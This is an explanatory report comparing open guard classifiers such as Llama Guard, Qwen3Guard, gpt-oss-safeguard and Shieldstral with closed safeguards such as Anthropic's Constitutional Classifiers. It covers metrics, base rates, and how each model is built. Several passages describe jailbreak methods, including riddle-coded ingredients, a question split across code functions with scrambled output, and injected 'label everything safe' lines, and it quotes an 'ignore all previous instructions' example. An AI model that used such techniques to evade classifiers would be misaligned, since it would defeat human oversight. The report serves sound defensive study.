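# Open-source guard classifiers compared with the closed safeguards of frontier AI developers

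## What safety classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that labels text or images entering or leaving an AI system as safe or unsafe, and often identifies the rule that unsafe content breaks. Companies use these classifiers alongside the large language model that answers their users, so that a request for bomb-making instructions is checked separately instead of being left to the model's own training. Safety classifiers are also commonly called guardrails, content filters or moderation models.

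In this report, guard models are safety classifiers that anyone can download and run. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run other classifiers on their own services and do not release them. A closed safeguard is one of these unreleased classifiers together with the monitoring and enforcement around it.

The split matters because of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. A company that serves a closed model can add its own checks around it, but someone who downloads an open-weight model has to supply them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for two open-weight models, the company cannot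 add protections or revoke access after release, and some developers will have to build extra safeguards to match those in OpenAI's own products.

Two questions remain. The first is how far open guard models trail closed safeguards in quality and in time. The second is whether deployers, the people and organisations that run a model for users, install them. There is some reason to doubt that they do. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety, reports that developers often struggle to find classifiers that suit their needs in behaviour, speed and performance.

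### Where a classifier sits

An input classifier checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and an output classifier checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Each catches things the other misses, as the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis explains in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison it ran in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA. Blocking a bad prompt early saves the compute that the main model would have used. But an innocent prompt can still lead to a harmful answer, which only an output check will catch. For example, an image generator might respond to a harmless description with an indecent picture.

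Chat products display an answer as the model writes it, so an output classifier that needs the complete answer forces the product either to hold the text back or to show it unchecked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers built at Anthropic that instead score the unfinished answer again at every token (a word or fragment of a word) and cut it off once the score is too high. The surrounding software must also stop the answer promptly when the classifier flags it. In one of the paper's tests, an apparent defeat of the classifier turned out to be an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag.

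A classifier can also read both sides of the exchange together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, shows why this helps, using a prompt that asks in a riddle how to make hydrochloric acid. The prompt renames the ingredients "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model answers in the same terms. The answer looks like poetry on its own, but the clues in the prompt make it recognizable as a recipe. The exchange classifier checks the prompt first, then keeps re-checking the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes. In this set-up, it used about 50% more computing than separate input and output classifiers, mainly because a larger model had to process the outputs.

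Another option is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the main model's internal states as input instead of the text. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such defences, classes these methods as "intra-processing", between the checks before the model and those after it. Because a probe needs access to the model's internals, the owner of a closed model or anyone running an open-weight model can add one, but a customer who reaches a closed model over the internet cannot.

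### Classifiers and trained refusals

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests on their own, without a classifier. This training is stored in the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it too, but a determined user can remove it with further training. A classifier is a separate piece of software. When it blocks a request, it typically replaces the model's answer with a fixed message and leaves the model unchanged. Its operator can update it without retraining the main model, and anyone who controls the server can leave it out.

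Large developers use both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for a model with advanced hacking abilities, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline abuse detection as separate layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this approach defence-in-depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that others remain when one fails.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a system give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. To succeed against a layered system, it must get the exchange past the classifier and still get the main model to produce the harmful content, a condition that Wang and colleagues state formally. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues are particularly concerned about these because a novice attempting a complicated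 process needs reliable answers to many questions in a row. Red-teaming is testing a system by having people or programs try to defeat it.

A block by the classifier and a refusal by the model can look identical to a user, and many published results add the two together. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts them separately, which is easy for whoever runs the test because a blocked prompt never reaches the model, so the two counts cannot overlap. With the same guard and the same target models, the guard's share of all refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on what text the guard received. This share doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented. But without it, a deployer can learn little about the guard from a claim that a guarded system refused nearly everything.

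### Guard model, callable service, closed safeguard

Outsiders cannot always compare OpenAI's moderation or Anthropic's classifiers directly with a downloaded guard model. What they can do differs a good deal from case to case.

Anyone who downloads an open-source guard model can run it on their own machines, test it with as many prompts as they like, retrain it, and decide what happens when it flags something.

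OpenAI runs the classifier behind its moderation endpoint on its own servers, but any developer with an account can send it text or images for free, within rate limits. The endpoint returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories (including harassment, self-harm instructions and graphic violence), and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. It doesn't block anything itself, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that rules based on particular scores may then need adjusting. Outsiders can therefore measure the classifier, as Artificial Analysis did, but they cannot keep the version they measured.

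Outsiders can observe a closed safeguard only through its effects. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for programmers who build on its Claude models, explains that a refused request still succeeds technically, but the response carries the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The refusal can come before any output or partway through an answer. The programmer receives no score and has no threshold to adjust, though another Claude model will often accept the request. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless security work and beneficial biology can trigger the classifiers. As of September 2026, it charges for refusals that come before any output in three categories, including "bio", because it measures few false positives there. It does not charge for such refusals in "cyber", which may mean that false positives are more common in that category.

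OpenAI's closed safeguards can also restrict a customer's account. The company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer's requests are repeatedly rated high-risk, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off the customer's access, usually after seven days. OpenAI may also delay an answer while it runs further checks, or block an individual end user. For suspicious hacking-related traffic, it returns a dedicated error code and temporarily suspends access.

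Because of these arrangements, most figures on closed safeguards come from the companies or from testers they invited. An outsider who sent thousands of dangerous prompts to estimate how many a safeguard catches would risk losing their account long before the sample was large enough. Results for OpenAI's moderation endpoint cannot replace such estimates, because the endpoint is separate from the checks that OpenAI runs around its own models.

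### Four counts and four rates

Take a set of exchanges that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, and run a classifier over it. Every exchange falls into one of four groups, which *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) defines in the standard way:

- true positives (TP): harmful, and the classifier flagged them
- false negatives (FN): harmful, and the classifier missed them
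- false positives (FP): harmless, but the classifier flagged them anyway
- true negatives (TN): harmless, and the classifier let them pass

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful items that the classifier flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged items that are in fact harmful |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless items that the classifier flags |
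| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

Some papers report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. A classifier can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or perfect precision by flagging only one obviously harmful case, so a high score on one measure doesn't imply a high score on the other. F1 is low when either is low. With recall at 90% and precision at 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, but F1 is 18%. All these measures depend on how people labelled the data, so a "false positive" may sometimes be a disagreement about what counts as harmful.

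Many classifiers produce a score and flag content that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless content. Recall and the false positive rate therefore depend on the threshold, and their values at the chosen threshold are the classifier's operating point. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat product should lean towards letting content through, and a clinical tool or a child-safety system towards catching everything. A comparison between two classifiers is most informative when both meet the same constraint. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before comparing how many attacks got through.

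Thresholds can also become outdated when the main model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this for an activation probe whose threshold stays fixed. It counts the probe as damaged if the false positive rate at least doubles, meaning the probe blocks too much, or falls to half or less, meaning it lets more through.

### Why rare harm makes the false positive rate decisive

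Suppose a hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 90%. The classifier catches 90 harmful exchanges and misses 10. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags about 50,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 500 flagged exchanges is harmful. With a false positive rate of 0.05% and the same recall, it flags about 500 harmless exchanges, and roughly one in seven flagged exchanges is harmful.

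Overall accuracy hides all of this. A classifier that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.99% of these exchanges.

The general relation, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives for rare events of any kind, is

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

where p is the share of items that are harmful. As p shrinks, the harmless items swamp the denominator. For flags to be right at least half the time, recall divided by the false positive rate must be at least (1 − p)/p. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violence, works this out for an event that occurs in 1% of cases: the tool must be 99 times likelier to flag a true case than a false one. In the example above harm occurs in 0.01% of cases, and the required ratio is 9,999. At 90% recall that means a false positive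 rate of about 0.009%.

Test sets contain a much larger share of harmful content than that. The Artificial Analysis comparison uses three, including XSTest, in which 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, and ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which roughly 7% are toxic. The table shows results for the same hypothetical classifier, with 90% recall throughout, on each of these two sets and on the million exchanges.

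| Data | Share harmful | False positive rate | Catches | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (450 prompts) | 44% | 5% | 180 | about 13 | 94% | 0.92 |
| ToxicChat (5,083 prompts) | about 7% | 5% | about 320 | about 236 | 58% | 0.70 |
| Illustrative traffic (1,000,000) | 0.01% | 5% | 90 | about 50,000 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Illustrative traffic (1,000,000) | 0.01% | 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% | 0.26 |

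The classifier is the same in the first three rows, but its F1 falls from 0.92 to nearly zero. A benchmark F1 score is useful for ranking classifiers on that benchmark, but a deployer cannot use it to predict how many flags will be mistakes. To predict that, the deployer needs the false positive rate on ordinary traffic and some idea of how rare harm is.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the flag. If the system blocks the user, false alarms on 5% of exchanges, or 50,000 in a million, would make many products intolerable. If it only sends the exchange to a slower, more thorough classifier, the same rate may be acceptable. Anthropic's newer system works this way, with a first stage that uses little compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second.

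Companies rarely know their false positive rate on live traffic, because nobody has labelled it. They can, however, measure the share of all exchanges that the system flags. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for that newer system, from a trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so if harm is as rare as in the example, the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%. It doesn't measure recall, which testers can estimate only by sending the system exchanges that they already know to be harmful.

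## How open guard models are built

An open guard model is usually an ordinary language model trained further to return a verdict on a conversation instead of continuing it. Guard models differ mainly in where their rules come from. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard learned a taxonomy, a fixed list of harm categories, during training. gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral are policy-reading classifiers, which take their rules as text each time they run. ShieldGemma falls between these two types. Prompt Guard checks only for attempts to manipulate the main model and doesn't judge harm.

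The table gives model sizes in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models generally need more memory and computing power.

| Guard model | Developer and year | Size | Licence | Output | What the deployer writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta, 2025 | 12B | Llama 4 Community License | "safe" or "unsafe", with categories | nothing, or changes to the category list |
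| ShieldGemma | Google, 2024 | 2B, 9B, 27B | Gemma terms of use | score | one harm definition per run |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI, 2024 | 7B | Apache 2.0 | three yes/no labels | nothing |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Meta, 2025 | 22M, 86M | Llama 4 Community License | score | nothing |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba, 2025 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Apache 2.0 | "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" | nothing |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, 2025 | 21B, 117B | Apache 2.0 | reasoning, then a label | a full policy |
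| Shieldstral | Mistral AI, 2026 | 3B | Apache 2.0 | score | a yes/no question |

### Llama Guard

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023. At the time, developers could check a chatbot's messages with tools made for moderating websites, such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Llama Guard* that these tools were inadequate because customers could reach them only over the internet and could neither change the policy nor retrain the model. The paper adds that the tools did not distinguish between users and AI systems, although users mostly ask for information and AI systems mostly provide it.

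Llama Guard's input is a single text, which the deployer's software assembles from four parts:

1. the task, which is to check either the user's messages or the AI's
2. a numbered list of harm categories, with or without a description of each
3. the conversation
4. the output format: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The question is borderline because the law restricts trade in tigers, but many people might ask out of curiosity. When the task is to check the user's message, the correct output is "safe". The chatbot then suggests stealing a tiger from a zoo. To check that answer, the software assembles a new input with a different task, and the correct output is "unsafe" followed by "O3", the code for criminal planning.

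Llama Guard can also give a score. Like any language model, it calculates a probability for every possible next token before it outputs one. "Safe" and "unsafe" are both single tokens in its vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token works as a score between 0 and 1. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model card for a later version, describes the same method. If the model gave the tiger question an 8% probability of "unsafe" and a 92% probability of "safe", it would normally output "safe", but a deployer who had set the threshold at 5% would still flag the question.

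This score covers all the categories together, because the model produces the category codes only after the first token. To get a score for one category, a deployer can run the model again with only that category on the list. Scoring each category on a list of 14 this way takes 14 runs.

The training set was small. The team took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and had an internal Llama model write answers, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team then labelled both the prompts and the answers. This gave 13,997 pairs, and the team kept a quarter of them for testing. Only 89 of the prompts involved suicide or self-harm, compared with 3,915 that involved criminal planning. The base model, Llama 2 7B, could already handle language well, so it only had to learn the labelling task. Training took about one pass through the data on a single machine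 with eight graphics processors (GPUs). A university lab could afford a project of this size.

Inan and colleagues also trained the model to follow whatever list of categories it received. In some examples, they removed categories that the text didn't violate. In others, they removed every category the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". A deployer can therefore delete a category and expect the model to stop flagging that kind of content. For instance, the deployer of a medical chatbot might need to delete the "specialized advice" category found in later versions of the model, because it covers medical advice.

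### From Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 4

Meta built later versions on newer Llama models. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion parameters and is based on Llama 3, according to *LlamaGuard 2 8B*, a page on the model-access service OpenRouter. Llama Guard 3 came in an 8B version for text in eight languages, an 11B version for images and a 1B version small enough for phones and similar devices. The 1B version has a slightly shorter list of categories, with 13 in Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. Meta recommends the 8B version for detecting abuse of code interpreters, the tools that let a chatbot run programs.

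Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, combines the text and image versions in one 12B model. Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a much larger "mixture of experts" model. In such a model, many layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Scout's expert layers have sixteen of these blocks plus a shared one that processes every token. According to the model card, *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, Meta deleted the routers and the sixteen optional blocks, kept the shared one, and trained what remained to classify content. The resulting model fits on a single GPU.

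Its taxonomy has 14 categories. Thirteen come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- defamation, privacy, intellectual property and false information about elections
- specialized advice, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content

Meta added the fourteenth, code interpreter abuse.

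For the tiger question, the closest category is non-violent crimes. Its description mentions theft, hacking and drug crimes but not the wildlife trade. The question doesn't ask for help with any of the listed crimes, so Llama Guard 4 should label it "safe". It should label the advice to steal a tiger from a zoo "unsafe", with the code "S2". A deployer who wanted to block questions about buying wild animals would have to rewrite the category's description or add a new category. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to do both, but Llama Guard 4 hasn't been trained specifically on categories a deployer adds.

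According to the same documentation, Llama Guard 4 judges an image together with the accompanying text, and Meta did not design it to classify an image alone. It also does not support AI-generated images, which rules it out as an output classifier for an image generator. The model card states that Llama Guard 4 supports text prompts in the same languages as Llama Guard 3, but the documentation's section on images states that the text should be in English because Meta optimized the model for English. A deployer with users in other languages would have to test it first.

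Llama Guard 4 is free to download, but applicants must give their full legal name, date of birth and organization. Its licence requires anyone who distributes a product containing the model to display "Built with Llama", and a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission from Meta. Several competitors use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution without such requirements.

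Some software developers have stayed with Llama Guard 3. For example, mozilla.ai maintains a wrapper, code that lets programmers call a guard model without assembling the input themselves. According to its documentation page, *Llama Guard*, the wrapper covers the 1B and 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4 because the newer model requires image-processing software. That software would burden a text-only product without benefiting it.

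In March 2026, Meta's documentation still described Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model, and there is no sign of a Llama Guard 5. Meta has continued to release open models for general use, including the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer in August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026).

### ShieldGemma and WildGuard

Google's ShieldGemma, built on its Gemma 2 models, takes a text and the definition of one harm, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text fits that definition. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Google trained ShieldGemma mainly on synthetic examples of four harms: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. Checking a text for all four requires running the model four times. ShieldGemma 2, a 4B model from 2025, handles images.

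Because the definition is part of the input, a deployer can replace it. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a guard model from the French company Mistral AI, therefore classes ShieldGemma as "adaptive", meaning that its developers designed the policy to be changed at run time. It classes Llama Guard 4 as not adaptive. The distinction isn't sharp, since Llama Guard's categories are also part of its input and Inan and colleagues report some success with new policies without retraining. Still, when Calvi and colleagues tested the models on unfamiliar categories, Llama Guard 4 did much worse than ShieldGemma.

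The same comparison, from July 2026, used ShieldGemma and ShieldGemma 2 as Google's entries. This suggests that Google had not replaced either model by then, although the comparison may have left out a newer one.

WildGuard, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, makes three fixed classifications in one run: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The refusal label is useful for testing, because refusing a prompt that WildGuard labels harmless may be a sign of excessive caution. WildGuard is based on Mistral 7B, and its training data include both plain harmful requests and many disguised as role-play or fiction. The deployer supplies only the conversation and receives labels without a score, so the standard output has no threshold to adjust.

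### Prompt Guard

Meta's Prompt Guard has the narrower task of detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page, email or other document to make an AI system obey the document's author instead of the user. The first version, from 2024, labeled text as benign, injection or jailbreak. Prompt Guard 2 labels it as benign or malicious. Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 alongside Llama Guard 4 and LlamaFirewall, a tool for running several guard models together, as SecurityWeek reported.

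Prompt Guard labels the form of an attack, regardless of its subject. It should pass the tiger question as benign. It may also pass a plain request for bomb-making instructions, because it contains no attempt to override the main model's rules. A request to ignore all previous instructions and tell a joke might count as malicious, even though the joke is harmless. Prompt Guard can therefore supplement a classifier such as Llama Guard but not replace it.

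Prompt Guard takes little compute to run. Its larger version has 86 million parameters, about 140 times fewer than Llama Guard 4. It is also an encoder, which processes its input in one pass and returns a probability for each label instead of writing an answer token by token. A deployer can therefore run it on every document that an AI agent opens without slowing the agent down much. It can only process 512 tokens at a time, so the deployer has to split longer documents and check each piece.

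### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard differs from Llama Guard mainly in having a third label, "controversial", and a version that checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. Qwen3Guard was trained on about 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, far more than the first Llama Guard.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is for content that some reasonable policies would treat as safe and others as unsafe. To find such content, Alibaba trained strict and lenient models and looked for examples on which they disagreed. Deployers decide how to treat the label, so they can choose between two levels of strictness without setting a numerical threshold. A children's education service could treat "controversial" as unsafe, while a tool for adult fiction writers could treat it as safe. Qwen3Guard therefore has two sets of results, which complicates comparisons with other guard models.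 Calvi and colleagues report the average of the two, which doesn't exactly describe either setting.

The standard version of Qwen3Guard outputs its verdict as text, like Llama Guard. The streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, instead has two small classification layers at the end of the model, one for the user's prompt and one for the response. As each token of the response arrives, the response layer labels the text so far. Suppose a chatbot answers the tiger question with a paragraph on wildlife law and then begins to explain how to break into a zoo. The streaming version can flag the answer within the first sentences about the break-in, and the deployer's software can then stop the response.

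Like Anthropic's closed classifiers, Qwen3Guard-Stream scores unfinished answers, but it is available to anyone. It is harder to install than a classifier that checks finished text. It takes tokens rather than words as input, so it works best with main models that split text into tokens the same way, mostly Alibaba's own Qwen models. With another model, the deployer has to convert the text as it arrives. The deployer also has to write the code that stops the answer.

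### gpt-oss-safeguard

A fixed taxonomy is a problem for any deployer whose rules differ from it. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which has no built-in taxonomy. The deployer writes a policy in ordinary language and sends it with the content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a label.

The tiger question could get different results under two invented policies. An online pet marketplace bans any message that seeks to buy or sell a wild animal. A homework-help service bans only requests for help in breaking the law. Under the marketplace's policy, the model would probably reason that a tiger is a wild animal and that the user wants to buy one, and label the message a violation. Under the homework service's policy, it would probably let the message pass because the user asks how a purchase works, not how to evade the law. Neither company has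 to retrain the model, and either can change its policy the same day.

The model writes out this reasoning, so the deployer can see which part of the policy led to a mistake. For example, if the model flagged a child's question about where zoos buy their tigers, the marketplace could add an exception. The reasoning is less dependable as a record of why the model reached its verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that it can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't match the policy.

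Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard started as gpt-oss models, OpenAI's open-weight models for general use. The 120b version has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them per token. It fits on a single H100, an expensive data-centre GPU, according to OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. The 20b version has 21 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion per token. TechInformed reports that it fits on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good desktop computer could run it. Both versions handle only text and require the harmony message format.

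OpenAI gives few details about the training data. It says it added no biological or cybersecurity data, as evidence that the new models are no more dangerous than the old ones. It also trained the models to put instructions in the system message first, then the developer's and then the user's. This ranking matters for a classifier because the content it checks may contain instructions, such as a line telling the model to label everything as safe. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard tended to follow the ranking less reliably than the original gpt-oss models, and could not explain why.

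gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner, a classifier that OpenAI uses internally and has not released. Safety Reasoner was somewhat more accurate in OpenAI's internal test. Deployers of gpt-oss-safeguard also don't get the system OpenAI built around Safety Reasoner. To limit compute and delay, OpenAI says it first runs smaller, faster classifiers to decide which content needs a closer look. In some cases, Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user already sees the answer, and OpenAI can still step in if the result is "unsafe". Deployers would have to build such a system themselves or run a long piece of reasoning on every message, though they can reduce the delay by choosing low reasoning effort instead of medium or high.

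OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly for complex risks. Some distinctions are easier to convey through examples than through a written policy. gpt-oss-safeguard is probably the better choice for a small company that needs a new rule quickly, but a large platform with a stable policy and a team of human moderators has good reason to train its own classifier.

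### Shieldstral

Shieldstral also takes its policy as text, but it skips the reasoning. Mistral AI released it in August 2026 under Apache 2.0. It has 3 billion parameters, handles text and images, and runs on a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. Its input has three fields:

- an instruction, which sets the context and how strict the model should be
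- a query, which is a single yes/no question such as "Does this content promote violence?"
- a document, which is the prompt, response or image to check

The model processes these once. It then computes a number for "yes" and another for "no", called logits, which measure how strongly it favours each word as the next token. The score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the two logits. Equal logits give a score of 0.5, which is also the threshold that Calvi and colleagues use. Only the difference between the logits matters, and the score rises towards 1 as "yes" pulls ahead.

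The homework service from the earlier example might check the tiger question with the query "Does this message ask for help in breaking the law?" Invented logits of 1 for "yes" and 3 for "no" would give a score of about 0.12, and the message would pass. The pet marketplace would instead ask "Does this message seek to buy a wild animal?" Invented logits of 4 for "yes" and 1 for "no" would give a score of about 0.95, and the same message would fail. The deployer can also adjust the result by asking for more or less strictness in the instruction or by moving the threshold.

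The harder problem was to make a small model answer the exact question it was given. A classifier that has only learned to separate safe from unsafe text will tend to answer "yes" to any question about a text that looks dangerous. Calvi and colleagues therefore trained Shieldstral on pairs in which the text stays the same and the question changes. In one example, the text encourages someone to set fire to a house while people are asleep inside. The right answer is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a related but different harm.

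About 45.2 million of Shieldstral's training examples are text from public datasets, which the team converted to the three-field format. Another 4.4 million are texts that a language model rewrote to violate one category but not a similar one, and 4.5 million involve images. The total of about 54 million is thousands of times larger than Llama Guard's original training set, but the two totals aren't directly comparable. Shieldstral's includes the same text again each time it appears with a different question, and the team also duplicated examples with the answer "yes" to balance the data, so the number of distinct texts must be considerably smaller.

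The team's own experiments show how much the rewritten texts contributed. They used a validation set with categories that differed from those in training:

| Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no safety training | 0% | 0% |
| Public data only | 90.8% | 46.0% |
| Public data and rewritten texts | 75.9% | 95.0% |
| Final combination | 92.0% | 85.7% |

Trained on public data alone, the model missed more than half of the violations. Training with the rewritten texts fixed that but caused many more false alarms. For the final version, the team blended the parameters of both models with a small contribution from Mistral AI's general-purpose Ministral model. This recovered the lost precision and kept most of the gain in recall. These results probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, because the same language models generated both the validation set and the rewritten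 training texts. The team used different language models to generate its final test set, and Shieldstral did well on it too, though gpt-oss-safeguard did better.

Shieldstral is faster than gpt-oss-safeguard because it outputs only a one-token verdict, with no explanation. This advantage shrinks when a deployer has many rules. Each run answers one question, so separate scores for 14 categories require 14 runs. The query also comes before the document in the input, so the model has to process the document again for every new question. A deployer can avoid this by asking one broad question, such as whether the content is harmful at all, but then cannot tell which rule the content broke.

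## How frontier developers build their closed safeguards

The best-documented closed safeguard is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the first system in January 2025 and a successor that uses much less compute, Constitutional Classifiers++, a year later. Google and OpenAI have published less about their safeguards, but both use some of the same parts.

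### From a constitution to training data

The constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that lists content to block and content to allow. In Sharma and colleagues' examples for chemical weapons, the blocked content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed content includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Without the list of allowed content, a classifier could easily learn to treat all of chemistry as dangerous.

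OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also starts from a written policy, but takes it as input every time it runs. Anthropic instead uses the constitution to produce training examples:

1. A language model without training in refusal writes questions that cover the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out any accidental refusals.
3. Language models paraphrase the examples, translate them and put them into known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes.
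4. A model that has received descriptions of known jailbreak techniques invents new attacks, including some that run over several messages.
5. The team adds ordinary harmless questions and answers from outside contractors.

This method lets Anthropic prepare for a new threat before any user has tried it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that an early version of the data had about 70,000 prompts, half of them seeking information on biological weapons. But invented conversations may not resemble real ones, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve the classifiers further.

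### The first system

The first system had separate input and output classifiers, both language models that Anthropic fine-tuned on this data. Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier could not have interpreted a coded answer without the prompt.

To stop a harmful answer partway through, the output classifier has to predict from the opening words whether the whole answer will be harmful. Let y be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and let p_t be the predicted probability of harm after token t. Training minimises

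loss = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t)

where the sum runs over every token in the answer. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the usual penalty for failing to predict the next token, which helps the classifier keep its general language ability, and λ sets its weight.

Cunningham and colleagues point out an unwanted side effect of this formula. If a chemistry lesson and a recipe for poison in the training data begin with the same sentence, the penalty pushes the classifier to give that sentence a 50% chance of harm, even though it is harmless.

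Anthropic's early prototype refused too many requests to be practical for everyday use. A later version, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. It also raised the share of refused traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 additional refusals per million exchanges. If only 100 of those million exchanges were harmful, as in the earlier example, nearly all of the additional refusals would be mistakes.

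### Adding a cheaper first stage

Attackers also found ways to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. In one method, they broke a forbidden question into fragments, hid them in the functions of a computer program, and instructed the main model to reassemble the question and answer it with brackets between the letters. The input classifier received what looked like ordinary code, and the output classifier received scrambled text.

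Anthropic's solution was the exchange classifier from the riddle example. It needed no new training method, because the team kept running its existing input classifier as the answer grew. But this took a lot of compute, so the team looked for a way to run the exchange classifier less often.

In a two-stage cascade, a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost as

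total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each stage on all traffic, and f is the share that the first stage passes on.

In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second stage on all traffic (0.33 + 0.10), and the first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost.

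The cascade therefore cuts compute by a factor of about 2.3. Cunningham and colleagues report a larger saving, a factor of 5.4, because they compare it with the older exchange classifier and had also switched to newer models and more efficient software. They credit the updated second-stage classifier alone with a threefold saving. Multiplying 3 by 2.3 gives almost 7 instead of 5.4, so the published figures aren't fully consistent. Rounding may explain part of the gap.

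Passing on less traffic would not have saved much more compute, because the system's compute figure would still be 0.33 even if the first stage passed on nothing. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used less compute.

### The activation probe

An activation probe costs almost nothing to run because the main model has already computed the internal states that the probe takes as input. After each token, the software gathers these states into one long list of numbers, ψ_t. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

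z_t = w · ψ_t + b

p_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_t))

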